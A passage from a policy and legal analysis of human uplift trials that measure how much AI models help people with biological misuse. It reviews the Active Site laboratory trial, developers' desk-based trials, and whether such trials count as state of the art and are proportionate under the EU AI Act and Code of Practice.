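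The recoding changes where people appear to have failed. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 did not complete the task. Under the original coding, 44 of those 48 had made the right choices, so they must have failed in the lab work. Under the new coding, only 17 had, and the other 31 had plans that could not have worked however well they did the lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues put much of the blame on the models, which made several consequential mistakes and performed badly on vague or poorly written prompts. Hong and colleagues had also noticed earlier that the models often recommended the wrong materials. In their data, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm but were no more likely to get it right.

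Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the success rate at the bench, because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with a workable plan. People who chose a workable plan were probably more careful or better informed than those who didn't, which would also help them at the bench. If none of the other 31 would have succeeded even with a workable plan, the rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20 per cent. The true rate for the whole group is probably between 20 and 41 per cent.

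The new coding may also go too far in the other direction. It uses each person's last attempt, so someone who began with a workable plan, failed in the lab and then switched to a bad plan counts as having failed at planning. A wrong choice isn't always due to the model either, because some participants may have misunderstood or ignored good advice. The control arm, which had no AI advice, did about as well, at 18 per cent, so planning was hard for everyone and the models of 2025 didn't make it easier.

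Even so, the reanalysis undermines a popular reading of the trial, that poor manual skill caused nearly all the failures and better models would therefore have made little difference. If bad advice caused more than half of the failures, better models could help considerably even if participants' manual skill did not improve.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

This builds on an older argument about tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words. A cook told to knead dough until it feels right, for example, can learn that feel only through practice. If making a biological weapon depends heavily on such knowledge, even a chatbot that can draw on every published paper will be of limited use to a beginner.

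In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Los Alamos researchers write that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person, and that there is a large gap between designing something dangerous and making it. The Active Site trial offers some support for this. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn things like sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration than from text. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped.

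SecureBio's scientists think the barrier is much lower. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order or spot common problems such as contamination takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years.

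Jia and colleagues concede that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. They argue that if so many ordinary people can learn laboratory work, inexperience is a poor safeguard.

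Most of those students, though, had teachers and a shared laboratory where someone could correct their mistakes. A lone attacker has neither, so the number of graduates is weak evidence about how quickly one would learn. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers, and its cell culture results support Jia and colleagues. The organisers had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control arm succeeded using only the internet.

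Few participants produced a virus, and the low success rates on the harder tasks could mean that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier or that the trial was too short. Participants had only eight weeks of half days, or about four working weeks, for all the tasks, and even Jia and colleagues allow months for learning to run a complete procedure.

If beginners can learn bench skills quickly from videos and practice, so can participants in the control arm. The overall risk would then be higher than sceptics think, but AI would add little uplift except in planning and troubleshooting.

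Those are the areas in which models do best on written tests. According to UK AISI, the best models are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. But a beginner has to judge whether to trust the answer, and in the cloning task many followed plans that an experienced biologist would probably have rejected. Recognising wrong advice requires the kind of expert judgement that both sides agree takes years to acquire, and a novice can do without it only if the model is nearly always right.

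### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes that misled people in the cloning task and that these models handle poor prompts better. The researchers infer that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but they are inferring people's performance from the quality of a model's advice, and the Active Site trial itself gives reason to be cautious about doing so.

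Other tests of recent models have had mixed results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that frontier models can handle many of the individual operations in molecular cloning but don't reliably combine them into a complete plan that would work. A typical failed plan looks competent, and only someone who already knows the subject would notice the error. An AI judge examined 142 plans that had passed an automatic check and found that 34 fell short, most often because they gave no workable way to get from the materials supplied to the finished DNA. This task is broader than Active Site's, in which participants chose from a short list of pieces, so models could have solved the narrower problem while still struggling with the broader one.

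Automation might reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. The first drafts contained errors, but the model corrected them when given the error messages, and all three real runs succeeded. Three runs is a very small sample, though, and even if the true success rate were only 50 per cent, all three would succeed about one time in eight. The researchers also had a robot and the knowledge to set it up, which many lone attackers would lack.

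No group appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026, so any estimate of what one would find is rough. In 2025, a third of the people in the AI arm who succeeded at cloning also completed the other core tasks. If that share stayed the same and better advice raised the arm's success at cloning from 16 per cent to 41 per cent, the upper estimate from the reanalysis, about 14 per cent of the arm would complete all three tasks, roughly twice the control arm's 6.6 per cent. This estimate is generous because the extra people who succeeded at cloning would probably be less skilled than the original 12.

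The forecasters expected much less. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7 per cent of the AI arm would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Half of their predictions for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent, very close to the 2025 result. They made these predictions before the reanalysis appeared, and might well have predicted higher rates if they had known how many of the failures began with a bad plan.

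Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial as models improve. But a second trial of the same size would have only about a quarter of the participants needed to reliably detect a doubling in novices' chances of success. Even if newer models had doubled those chances, the trial could easily find no significant difference again.

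## Where uplift trials fall on the scale

TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, places a method on the legal scale by asking whether experts recognise it and whether it has been proven in practice. The answers differ for desk-based and laboratory uplift trials. Developers rely mostly on desk-based trials, although many specialists have little confidence in them.

### Recognition by specialists

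Specialists broadly agree on the basic method. In its classification of evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes controlled studies as a common way to measure how much a model helps people achieve something. The UK AI Security Institute and RAND both treat such studies as a distinct type of evaluation, and RAND has published preliminary advice on running evaluations rigorously.

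They agree much less on the details. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations after consulting 23 experts, but it covers only benchmarks. In an appendix, they offer "preliminary guidance" on uplift trials and say that the field has no standards for designing or reporting such trials. They refer researchers to the rules of other fields, such as CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials.

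The position had changed little by May 2026, when *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* called its guidelines a starting point and "not a finalized standard". It compared them to a set of open-science guidelines that appeared in 2015 and took ten years of use and revision to reach their present form.

Even the word "uplift" has several meanings. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND uses it for any improvement in people's performance that comes from access to AI, while the UK institute uses it for help to people who intend harm. Anthropic uses it much as the UK institute does but doesn't define how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for the improvement from one model to the next, which involves no people.

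Researchers also disagree about statistics. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis tests for these studies, whereas *Principles and Guidelines* recommends making them ten times stricter than usual. The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus among its members on a biosafety threshold, the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards, but that consensus doesn't cover how to run a trial.

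Desk-based trials also use written tasks in place of a real attempt. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift trials, and many found this substitution "highly dubious". But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rates Anthropic's desk-based trials with experts as the most relevant to risk of the indicators it compares, while noting that nobody has standardised them.

The two kinds of trial also measure different things, so the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing their estimates directly. A risk ratio of 3.5 on written questions and one of 1.4 in the laboratory could both be correct for the same model.

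### Disputes common to all the trials

Whatever the format, people disagree about who should take part in a trial, what the control arm may use, how long a result stays valid and how much researchers may publish. A developer could cite any of these disagreements as a reason not to run a trial.

#### Novices or experts

Uplift trials recruit novices to test whether a model could make an unskilled person dangerous, and biologists to test whether it helps people who are already close to succeeding. Suppose a model raises the chance of completing a dangerous task from 1 to 3 per cent for novices and from 30 to 45 per cent for biologists. The risk ratio is higher for novices (3 versus 1.5), but the absolute gain is larger for biologists (15 percentage points versus 2). The total effect also depends on how many people try. With 1,000 novices and 20 biologists, the model would add about 20 successes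 among the novices and 3 among the biologists.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states and well-funded groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a small gain could matter more because they have the staff and laboratories to use it. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each type of user.

This answers most of the objection. People can disagree about which attackers to worry about without doubting that trials work. But the evidence is lopsided, because nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts. According to the METR essay on the Active Site trial, such trials are likely to be substantially harder to run, partly because success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

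Convenience is a worse reason for choosing participants. McCaslin and colleagues report that some organisations test their own staff, or only people with security clearance. These participants may know more than most attackers, and they may share answers if they know one another.

#### A control arm without AI

Attackers can already use free AI models, so comparing a new model with the internet alone may overstate how much danger it adds. Reflection therefore ran its trial without an internet-only arm and compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open model that anyone could already download. Ten people used Beam and another ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. This comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to release Beam, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is already available.

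Gradual increases can go unnoticed. If each of ten successive models helps people 20 per cent more than the one before, the tenth helps about 6.2 times as much as the model before the first (1.2^10). A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor, and worried only about a doubling, would never see cause for concern. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

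Another drawback is that a few participants can determine the results. In Reflection's study, 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's points. The study compared two models without an internet-only arm, so it couldn't measure how much either one helped and, strictly speaking, wasn't an uplift trial.

The best reply is to use three arms: the new model, the best model already available, and no AI. Comparing the new model with no AI shows how much AI has changed the danger in total, and comparing it with the existing model shows how much of that change is due to the new release. The arm without AI needs a fixed definition. McCaslin and colleagues mention that Anthropic has limited control participants to the kind of online resources available in 2023, which keeps the baseline steady as AI-written material spreads across the web.

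#### Results that age

Developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. A benchmark can be rerun on each one overnight, but repeating a trial requires new participants.

If a trial finds that a model helps people a great deal, the warning remains useful because later models will probably help at least as much. A finding of little or no uplift, which developers would prefer, may hold only until the next release.

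The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests. If a trial shows that high benchmark scores still don't lead to success in the laboratory, developers have better grounds for relying on benchmarks for the next few months. One trial can cover several models, because adding another is straightforward once the participants are in place. According to the essay, this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. It doesn't help with a model like Beam, which people can download and keep.

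#### Secrecy

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, who expected that three would never be published because of security or commercial concerns. Developers publish summaries, but one interviewee complained that these often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an attack. Outsiders need such details to judge a trial.

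But most of the missing details, such as the number of participants, the time limit and how closely the graders agreed, wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Gupta and colleagues published Amazon's entry requirements, group sizes and thresholds for trials on all four types of weapon. Reflection described how its scoring worked, and its contractor left several key steps out of the scoring guide so that it could not serve as instructions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement alongside the results.

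### Which developers have run trials

Five developers have published results from trials with human participants:

| Developer | Model | Compared with | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | Internet | None; the model was already on sale |
| Meta, 2024 | Llama 3 | Internet | No known change |
| Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Claude Opus 4 and several later models | Internet | Contributed to stricter safeguards for Opus 4 |
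| Amazon, 2026 | An unnamed model before release | Internet search | New safeguards and a retest before wider release |
| Reflection, 2026 | Beam | Another AI model | One input to the decision to release |

Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI don't appear to have published a trial of their own. All the trials in the table were desk-based. No developer seems to have published a laboratory trial that affected a release, although Reflection says it has begun work on laboratory trials for more capable models.

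Amazon's trial is the clearest case of a result changing what a developer did. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon invited more than 7,000 people and obtained usable plans from 527. Amazon had decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if the model improved at least one measure of plan quality by a tenth of its scale or more. The improvement also had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one.

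Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then trained the model on examples of the dangerous requests and updated its content filter, and a follow-up test found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold. (The retest shows that the safeguards worked on these participants, not that the model had lost the knowledge.)

The trial also gave Amazon information that a test of the model's answers would have missed. Experts judged some of the model's instructions to be as good as an expert's in all four fields, from 19 per cent of the sample in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry. All four figures exceeded Amazon's 10 per cent threshold for expert-level instructions, so Amazon would have been concerned about every field if it had looked only at the quality of the instructions. The comparison with a control arm narrowed the concern to one field.

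Reflection reports a similar contrast. All 13 open models it tested beat the reference score for expert biologists on questions about human pathogens, scoring 48 to 61 per cent against the experts' 31. Yet most people who used two of those models to write a plan scored zero. The participants had no scientific education and only five hours, so the task may have been too hard for them. But the gap is large enough to show that the benchmark score alone is weak evidence of what such people can do.

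The record of five developers and two changed decisions is modest, but it probably understates how often developers use trials. Only one of the 16 practitioners in the study by Paskov and colleagues worked for an AI company. The researchers tried repeatedly to recruit more, and they attributed the low number to limits on what companies allow their staff to disclose.

### Can a developer buy a trial?

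A developer can buy most of the parts of a desk-based trial, though the market is small. Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, designed Reflection's scoring guide, and several of its staff helped write Amazon's framework. Another company recruited Reflection's participants. Anthropic and OpenAI also bought parts of their trials from outside firms.

Laboratory trials are harder to obtain. Signature Science (2026), an American contractor, describes itself as a provider in this field and designs laboratory tests of how much AI models help people with biological and chemical work. Active Site has run one large trial, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, and intends to run more. Developers can therefore also share the cost of a trial.

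Laboratory trials seem to be limited more by a shortage of people than of laboratories. According to the METR essay, the Active Site trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, and the main obstacle to running more trials is a lack of talented staff, especially in operations. Later trials should be quicker to set up, the essay says, because the team has now learned how to do it. Even so, a developer would probably find nobody able to start a large laboratory trial next month.

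### Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as well as to use advanced methods. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed these three qualities and a fourth for European evaluations eight months before the Code appeared, when no standards for such evaluations existed.

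**Internal validity** means that the result is sound for the people and conditions in the trial. Random assignment gives uplift trials an advantage here over almost every other kind of evaluation, but secret use of AI in the control arm, model updates and small numbers can make the result unreliable. Statistical strength belongs here too, although *Principles and Guidelines* treats it as a separate quality, because a regulator could hardly call a finding sound if chance could easily have produced it. Active Site's trial does well on internal validity for the simpler tasks. Anthropic's testing, with groups of 8 to 10, and Reflection's trial do much worse.

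**External validity** means that the result also holds outside the trial. Laboratory trials do better here than desk-based trials because participants do at least some of the physical work that a real attempt would need. Desk-based trials rely on the assumption that a better plan raises the chance of success. Neither kind can use real attackers or real weapons. Benchmarks are even further from reality, so a developer that rejected trials on this ground would struggle to defend relying on benchmarks instead.

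**Reproducibility** is the weakest point. *Principles and Guidelines* distinguishes rerunning the same analysis on the same data, trying a different analysis on the same data, and repeating the study with new people. SecureBio and RAND researchers did something close to the second when they recoded the cloning task from Active Site's trial. No group appears to have repeated a full trial with new people. That matters because only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them on new data, and the repeat studies typically find effects less than half the original size.

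A trial can be reproducible even if nobody has reproduced it, as long as its description is good enough for someone else to follow. Amazon's and Active Site's descriptions are probably good enough. Anthropic's published summaries are not, though the company could give the AI Office a fuller account in confidence.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code also requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match what potential misusers could do, as explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which checks eight developers against this appendix. The paper's examples of elicitation measures are all technical, such as better prompts, extra tools and further training of the model. In an uplift trial the users need preparation too, so a developer that trained its participants for an afternoon would have met only part of this requirement.

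### "Standardised protocols"

The word "standardised" in Article 55 is probably the best argument for a developer that doesn't want to run trials. No standards body has published a protocol for uplift trials, and each developer chooses its own tasks, participants and scoring. According to Reflection's report, the client can adjust the weights in Nemesys Insights' scoring guide, so two developers could buy the same guide and get results that aren't comparable.

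The word has another ordinary meaning, however. Teachers call an exam standardised when every candidate answers the same questions under the same conditions and examiners mark the answers by the same rules. In this sense, a protocol is standardised if the organisers fix it in advance and apply it to everyone. A well-run trial with a registered plan meets that description, and Amazon went further by reusing its framework for the retest.

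The narrower meaning would also exclude much of what developers do now. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers sometimes change published benchmarks substantially without explaining how. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one, for good reasons. If only protocols from a standards body met Article 55, hardly any current evaluation of dangerous capabilities would comply. A court would be reluctant to read the article as imposing a duty that developers had no means of fulfilling.

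The wider meaning is therefore more plausible for now, though a harmonised standard could change that. A standard that covered uplift trials would settle the question in their favour. If it left them out, a developer could reasonably treat the omission as deliberate.

### State of the art or state of science?

A rough version of TeleTrusT's scoring for uplift trials might look like this, where 1 stands for the state of science, 2 for the state of the art in the German sense, and 3 for the generally accepted rules:

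| Question | Desk-based trials | Laboratory trials |
|---|---|---|
| Do specialists recommend them? | 2 | 2 |
| Do specialists trust the tasks as substitutes for real misuse? | 1 | 2 |
| Do specialists agree on a protocol? | 1 | 1 |
| *Average for recognition* | *1.3* | *1.7* |
| Have results changed developers' decisions? | 2 | 1 |
| Can a developer buy a trial? | 2 | 2 |
| *Average for proof in practice* | *2.0* | *1.5* |

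Neither kind of trial scores a 3 on anything, so neither belongs among the generally accepted rules. The two criteria average about 1.7 for desk-based trials and 1.6 for laboratory trials, which puts both just on the state-of-the-art side of the halfway point.

These scores are judgements, and the one for laboratory trials is fragile because it depends on treating Signature Science's offer and Active Site's plans as a real market. If they don't count, the laboratory average drops to about 1.3, which is clearly in the state of science. TeleTrusT's market-entry rule supports the same classification. The score for desk-based trials would also fall below halfway without the Anthropic and Amazon decisions, but those are well documented.

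The case that uplift trials are state of the art also draws on medicine, where researchers have used randomised trials for decades. This argument is only partly convincing, because a mature method can run into new problems in a new field. Paskov and colleagues sorted nine difficulties with uplift trials by how well existing remedies work. For four of them, including finding suitable participants and documenting the study, the standard remedies are still largely adequate. For another four, including the choice of control arm and leaks between the arms, other fields have faced the same problems but their remedies aren't sufficient. The ninth, a model that changes during the study, has little or no precedent.

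Because the Code mentions uplift studies, it is hard to argue that they were too obscure for a signatory to have considered, but the mention can't establish how mature the method is.

On the other side, uplift trials have no common protocol and no replications, and researchers have published only one large laboratory trial. The missing protocol is less serious, because under the Kalkar decision a method can be state of the art without general recognition. The shortage of laboratory trials is more serious, because with only one large example, nobody knows whether a second team would get a similar result or even be able to finish the trial.

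### What rarity proves

Few developers run uplift trials, but that alone doesn't show that the method is immature. A method may be rare because it doesn't work, because it is expensive, or because the people who would have to use it dislike what they might find. Only the first reason is evidence about its technical maturity.

If the law judged a test's maturity by how many companies used it, companies could keep the test from becoming compulsory by skipping it. For example, most lift manufacturers might skip a reliable test for a dangerous fault because it is expensive and sometimes delays a new model. The German middle level avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what most companies do.

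The evidence suggests that uplift trials are rare mainly because of practical obstacles. The people who ran the Active Site trial mention a shortage of staff and a mismatch with release schedules, rather than a finding that the method fails. Gupta and colleagues list the cost of using human experts as a limitation of Amazon's framework. Such obstacles may excuse a developer, but they don't change the level the method has reached. Rarity isn't evidence of quality either, because there have been fewer chances to find faults in a rarely used method.

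On the German scale, desk-based trials have probably entered the state of the art, but only just. Laboratory trials are still in the state of science or just leaving it.

### The outcome under the Code's definition

The Code's definition doesn't require a method to be on the market. This removes the main doubt about laboratory trials, because researchers have carried out a large one and described it in detail. Desk-based trials qualify even more easily. Both kinds are therefore very likely state of the art for a signatory.

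But the definition applies to the method, while Appendix 3.1 applies to how a developer carries it out. A signatory that gave a model to eight people, asked one expert to mark their plans and published a paragraph about the result would be using a state-of-the-art method badly. Most of the trials developers have published would probably fail at least one of the appendix's requirements. Amazon's comes closest to meeting them. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model, and Amazon added an expert when scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale.

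Measure 3.2 still lets a signatory answer the same question with another state-of-the-art method. For a weak model, a very low benchmark score is enough, and a trial would add little.

This route is becoming unavailable for the strongest models. The METR essay points out that benchmarks could once rule out danger because models scored below experts, but models now beat experts on most of them. A high score shows only that the danger is possible. A signatory with such a model can assume it is dangerous and apply its strictest safeguards, or it can measure how much the model helps people. If it instead relies on the benchmark to argue that the model is safe, it will find it hard to show that its evaluation was appropriate.

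A developer that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue that laboratory trials are too new, because it can rely on the narrower sense of "state of the art" in EU product-safety law. That argument is weak for desk-based trials, because competitors have bought them from outside firms and used them to decide how to release their models.

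## Whether proportionality would excuse a developer

A developer could accept that uplift trials are state of the art and still object that a trial costs too much, or takes too long, for what the developer would learn. This is a proportionality argument, and proportionality can mean three things here. It is a general principle of EU law that restrains public authorities. In some technical laws, it limits how much a company must spend to reach the state of the art. In the Code of Practice, it ties a developer's effort to the risk its model poses.

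### The principle that restrains public authorities

The leading case is the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990). Makers of veterinary medicines challenged an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The judges held that such a ban is lawful only if it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. The authority must choose the least onerous measure that would achieve the aim, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. The judges upheld the ban because they gave EU lawmakers wide discretion and thought the aim important enough to justify heavy losses for some traders.

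The same test applies to measures that only cost businesses money. Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, an encyclopaedia article, traces this to the 1989 *Schräder* case, which concerned financial charges. An order to run an uplift trial would be closer to such a charge than to a ban.

Mougan and colleagues call the three steps suitability, necessity and balancing, and apply them to AI evaluations. A suitable evaluation reflects real conditions, can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, relates to the risk in question and meets scientific standards. Uplift trials do well on realism and relevance, but are weak at detecting changes when few people in either arm succeed. A developer could fairly call such a trial unsuitable, but the obvious remedy is a larger trial or easier milestones.

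Proportionality binds the Commission and other public bodies, so a developer can't use it to exempt itself. The developer can argue that Article 55 should not be read as demanding excessive effort, since EU courts interpret legislation in line with general principles where the wording allows. It can also challenge a particular decision as disproportionate, such as a fine for not running a trial.

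A developer would have a better chance of overturning a fine than most other Commission decisions. EU courts usually give the Commission considerable discretion on complex technical questions. But under Article 101, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission must also find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A developer that had documented sensible reasons for choosing another method would be in a much better position than one that had never considered a trial.

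It is less clear that the Commission could order a trial directly. Article 93 lets it request that developers take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission could still fine a developer for breaching Article 55 or evaluate the model itself, and it could require safeguards if that evaluation raised serious concern.

### Cost limits in technical laws

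Some laws that require the state of the art also limit how much a manufacturer must spend on it. The official guide to the Machinery Directive, which KAN quotes, says manufacturers should use the most effective technical means available at a reasonable cost. Whether a cost is reasonable depends on the total cost of that category of machine and on how serious the harm would be. A €2,000 guard would probably cost too much for a €500 drill that might bruise a finger, but not for a €200,000 press that could crush a hand.

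The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a similar clause. In the version the United Kingdom kept, *Article 32 Security of processing* lists "the costs of implementation" alongside the state of the art and the risk to people. Under Germany's IT Security Act of 2015, a precaution was appropriate if the effort it required was not out of proportion to the consequences of a failure.

Article 55 has no such clause. The omission looks deliberate, because Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content, does mention the costs of implementation. The closest equivalent is Recital 109, which says that the rules on general-purpose models should be proportionate to the type of provider, and that simplified procedures for small companies should not involve excessive cost. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't add an exception to it, and this one mentions cost only for small companies.

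EU law on medical devices shows what can happen when a safety rule excludes cost. It required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that allowed manufacturers to weigh costs against benefits, according to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. The European version of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risks, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document.

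Reading Article 55 without a limit would cause the same problem, because a developer can always recruit more participants or test another route to a weapon. A court would therefore probably accept some limit. Judging by the Machinery Directive guide, that limit would be generous to makers of machinery that can do little damage, but would excuse little where many people could die.

Recital (c) of the European Commission's Code says that assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. It refers to Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, which mentions the severity and probability of those risks. Neither passage mentions cost. The recital excuses a developer from elaborate tests of a model that poses little risk, but supports asking for more when the risk is high.

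The Code's definition of "appropriate" is no more helpful to a developer that objects to the expense. It covers methods that are "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which matches the first two steps of the EU proportionality test but leaves out balancing. A signatory would have to rely on the general principle of proportionality for that step.

### Price, staff and time

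The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR essay. Of the two biology benchmarks the essay uses for comparison, the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench an estimated $2.9 million. A developer can rerun a benchmark on its next model for very little. But the yearly costs of trials and benchmarks are closer than this suggests, because models now outperform experts on most benchmarks within months, so each benchmark is useful only for a short time.

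A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1.9 million about every 20 minutes. The trial had 153 participants, too few to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. A trial that could do so would need about 640 people and would cost about $8 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants. It would probably cost less, because most of the expense is fixed.

Staffing is a bigger obstacle. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, including the time to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. Even a rich company can't shorten that time much by spending more if few people know how to do the work.

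The most serious burden is time. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams need enough time, and at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most risks and methods. The laboratory phase of the Active Site trial alone lasted eight weeks. The Code could still require such a trial, because the 20 days are a minimum for typical cases and the same passage adjusts the time to the method and its novelty. But the figure suggests that the drafters were thinking of quicker tests.

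Many desk-based trials would fit into 20 business days. Anthropic gave its participants up to two days to write a plan, which leaves more than three weeks for preparation and grading if the participants are already available. But some trials take longer. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the ten people who answered most of the written questions worked on them over two months.

### A break-even calculation

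A rough calculation shows how much more delay matters than price. Suppose that an attack carried out with a model's help would do $100 billion of harm. This is equivalent to 10,000 deaths if each is valued at $10 million, which is close to the figures US regulators use. A trial that costs $1.9 million pays for itself if the decisions it changes lower the chance of that attack by at least:

$1.9 million / $100 billion = 0.000019, or about 1 in 53,000

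Most trials won't change any decision. If one trial in ten leads a developer to strengthen its safeguards, each change has to lower the chance of an attack by about 1 in 5,300. That still seems a modest requirement.

Now suppose the developer earns $50 billion a year and delays a release by eight weeks to wait for the result. If it earned nothing in that time, it would lose 8/52 of its yearly revenue, or $7.7 billion. The trial would then have to lower the chance of the attack by 7.7 percentage points, about 4,000 times as much as before.

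| Burden counted | Cost | Necessary fall in the chance of a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the Active Site trial | $1.9 million | 0.0019 percentage points (1 in 53,000) |
| Price of a trial with 640 people | $8 million | 0.008 percentage points (1 in 12,500) |
| Two-week delay that costs a tenth of revenue | $190 million | 0.19 percentage points (1 in 520) |
| Eight-week delay that costs a tenth of revenue | $770 million | 0.77 percentage points (1 in 130) |
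| Eight-week delay that costs all revenue | $7.7 billion | 7.7 percentage points (1 in 13) |

The last row is an upper limit, because the company would keep selling its older models and many customers would buy the new one later. A loss of a tenth of revenue is more plausible, but this is a guess.

A survey of forecasters about the Active Site trial can help check whether such reductions are realistic. Before they saw the trial's result, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent. If the outbreak did a trillion dollars of damage, removing that risk entirely would be worth $3 billion. On these figures, a trial that cost $7.7 billion in lost revenue would always cost more than it saved. One that cost $770 million would have to remove about a quarter of the risk, which is a lot to expect from one trial of one company's model. But a trial that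 caused no delay and cost $1.9 million would have to remove only about one part in 1,600.

These figures are rough. The forecast covers a single year and includes outbreaks unrelated to AI, and the worst outbreaks would do far more than a trillion dollars of damage. A company's lost revenue is also a poor measure of what society loses, because some of that money goes to competitors and the figure omits the benefits lost to people who would have used the model for medical research. No court would decide the case by this arithmetic alone, but the gap between a trial's price and the cost of delay is so large that more careful assumptions would be unlikely to close it.

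Developers can avoid part of the delay. Signatories must already estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached, so they can use that forecast to recruit participants and obtain ethics approval before the model is finished. They can also give vetted users early access while the trial runs, since the Code lists staged access among its examples of safeguards. Mougan and colleagues consider how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted" when weighing the burden, and developers usually choose their own launch dates. A developer that fixed its launch date first and then pleaded lack of time would therefore have a weak case.

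### Lighter tests

The necessity step lets a developer refuse a burdensome evaluation only if a less burdensome one would be at least as effective. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model towards the flawed code, so a model's failure is reassuring but its success proves little. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. All three pass the necessity step because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others provides at a lower burden.

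The choice among these tests then depends on balancing their costs against their benefits. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheapest test and moving to a more demanding one if the results are inconclusive or indicate a higher risk. For biological misuse, a developer could start with benchmarks, then run a desk-based trial, and finally a laboratory trial. The strongest models score too high on benchmarks for the results to be conclusive, so their developers have to go on to the desk-based trial.

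A desk-based trial is often enough for the decision the developer faces. If it finds a large uplift, the developer can strengthen its safeguards without waiting to see whether people would also succeed in a laboratory. If a large, well-run desk-based trial finds little uplift, a laboratory trial will usually add less, although it could still reveal help that a written task misses, such as diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph. A laboratory trial is most clearly necessary when a developer admits that its model improves people's plans but wants to weaken or omit safeguards because it thinks novices would fail at the physical work, since no lighter trial can test that claim directly.

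Mougan and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a method for deciding when two evaluations are equally informative. Until someone develops one, the comparison will involve judgement, and a court will probably give more weight to the Commission's judgement than to the developer's.

### Pooled trials

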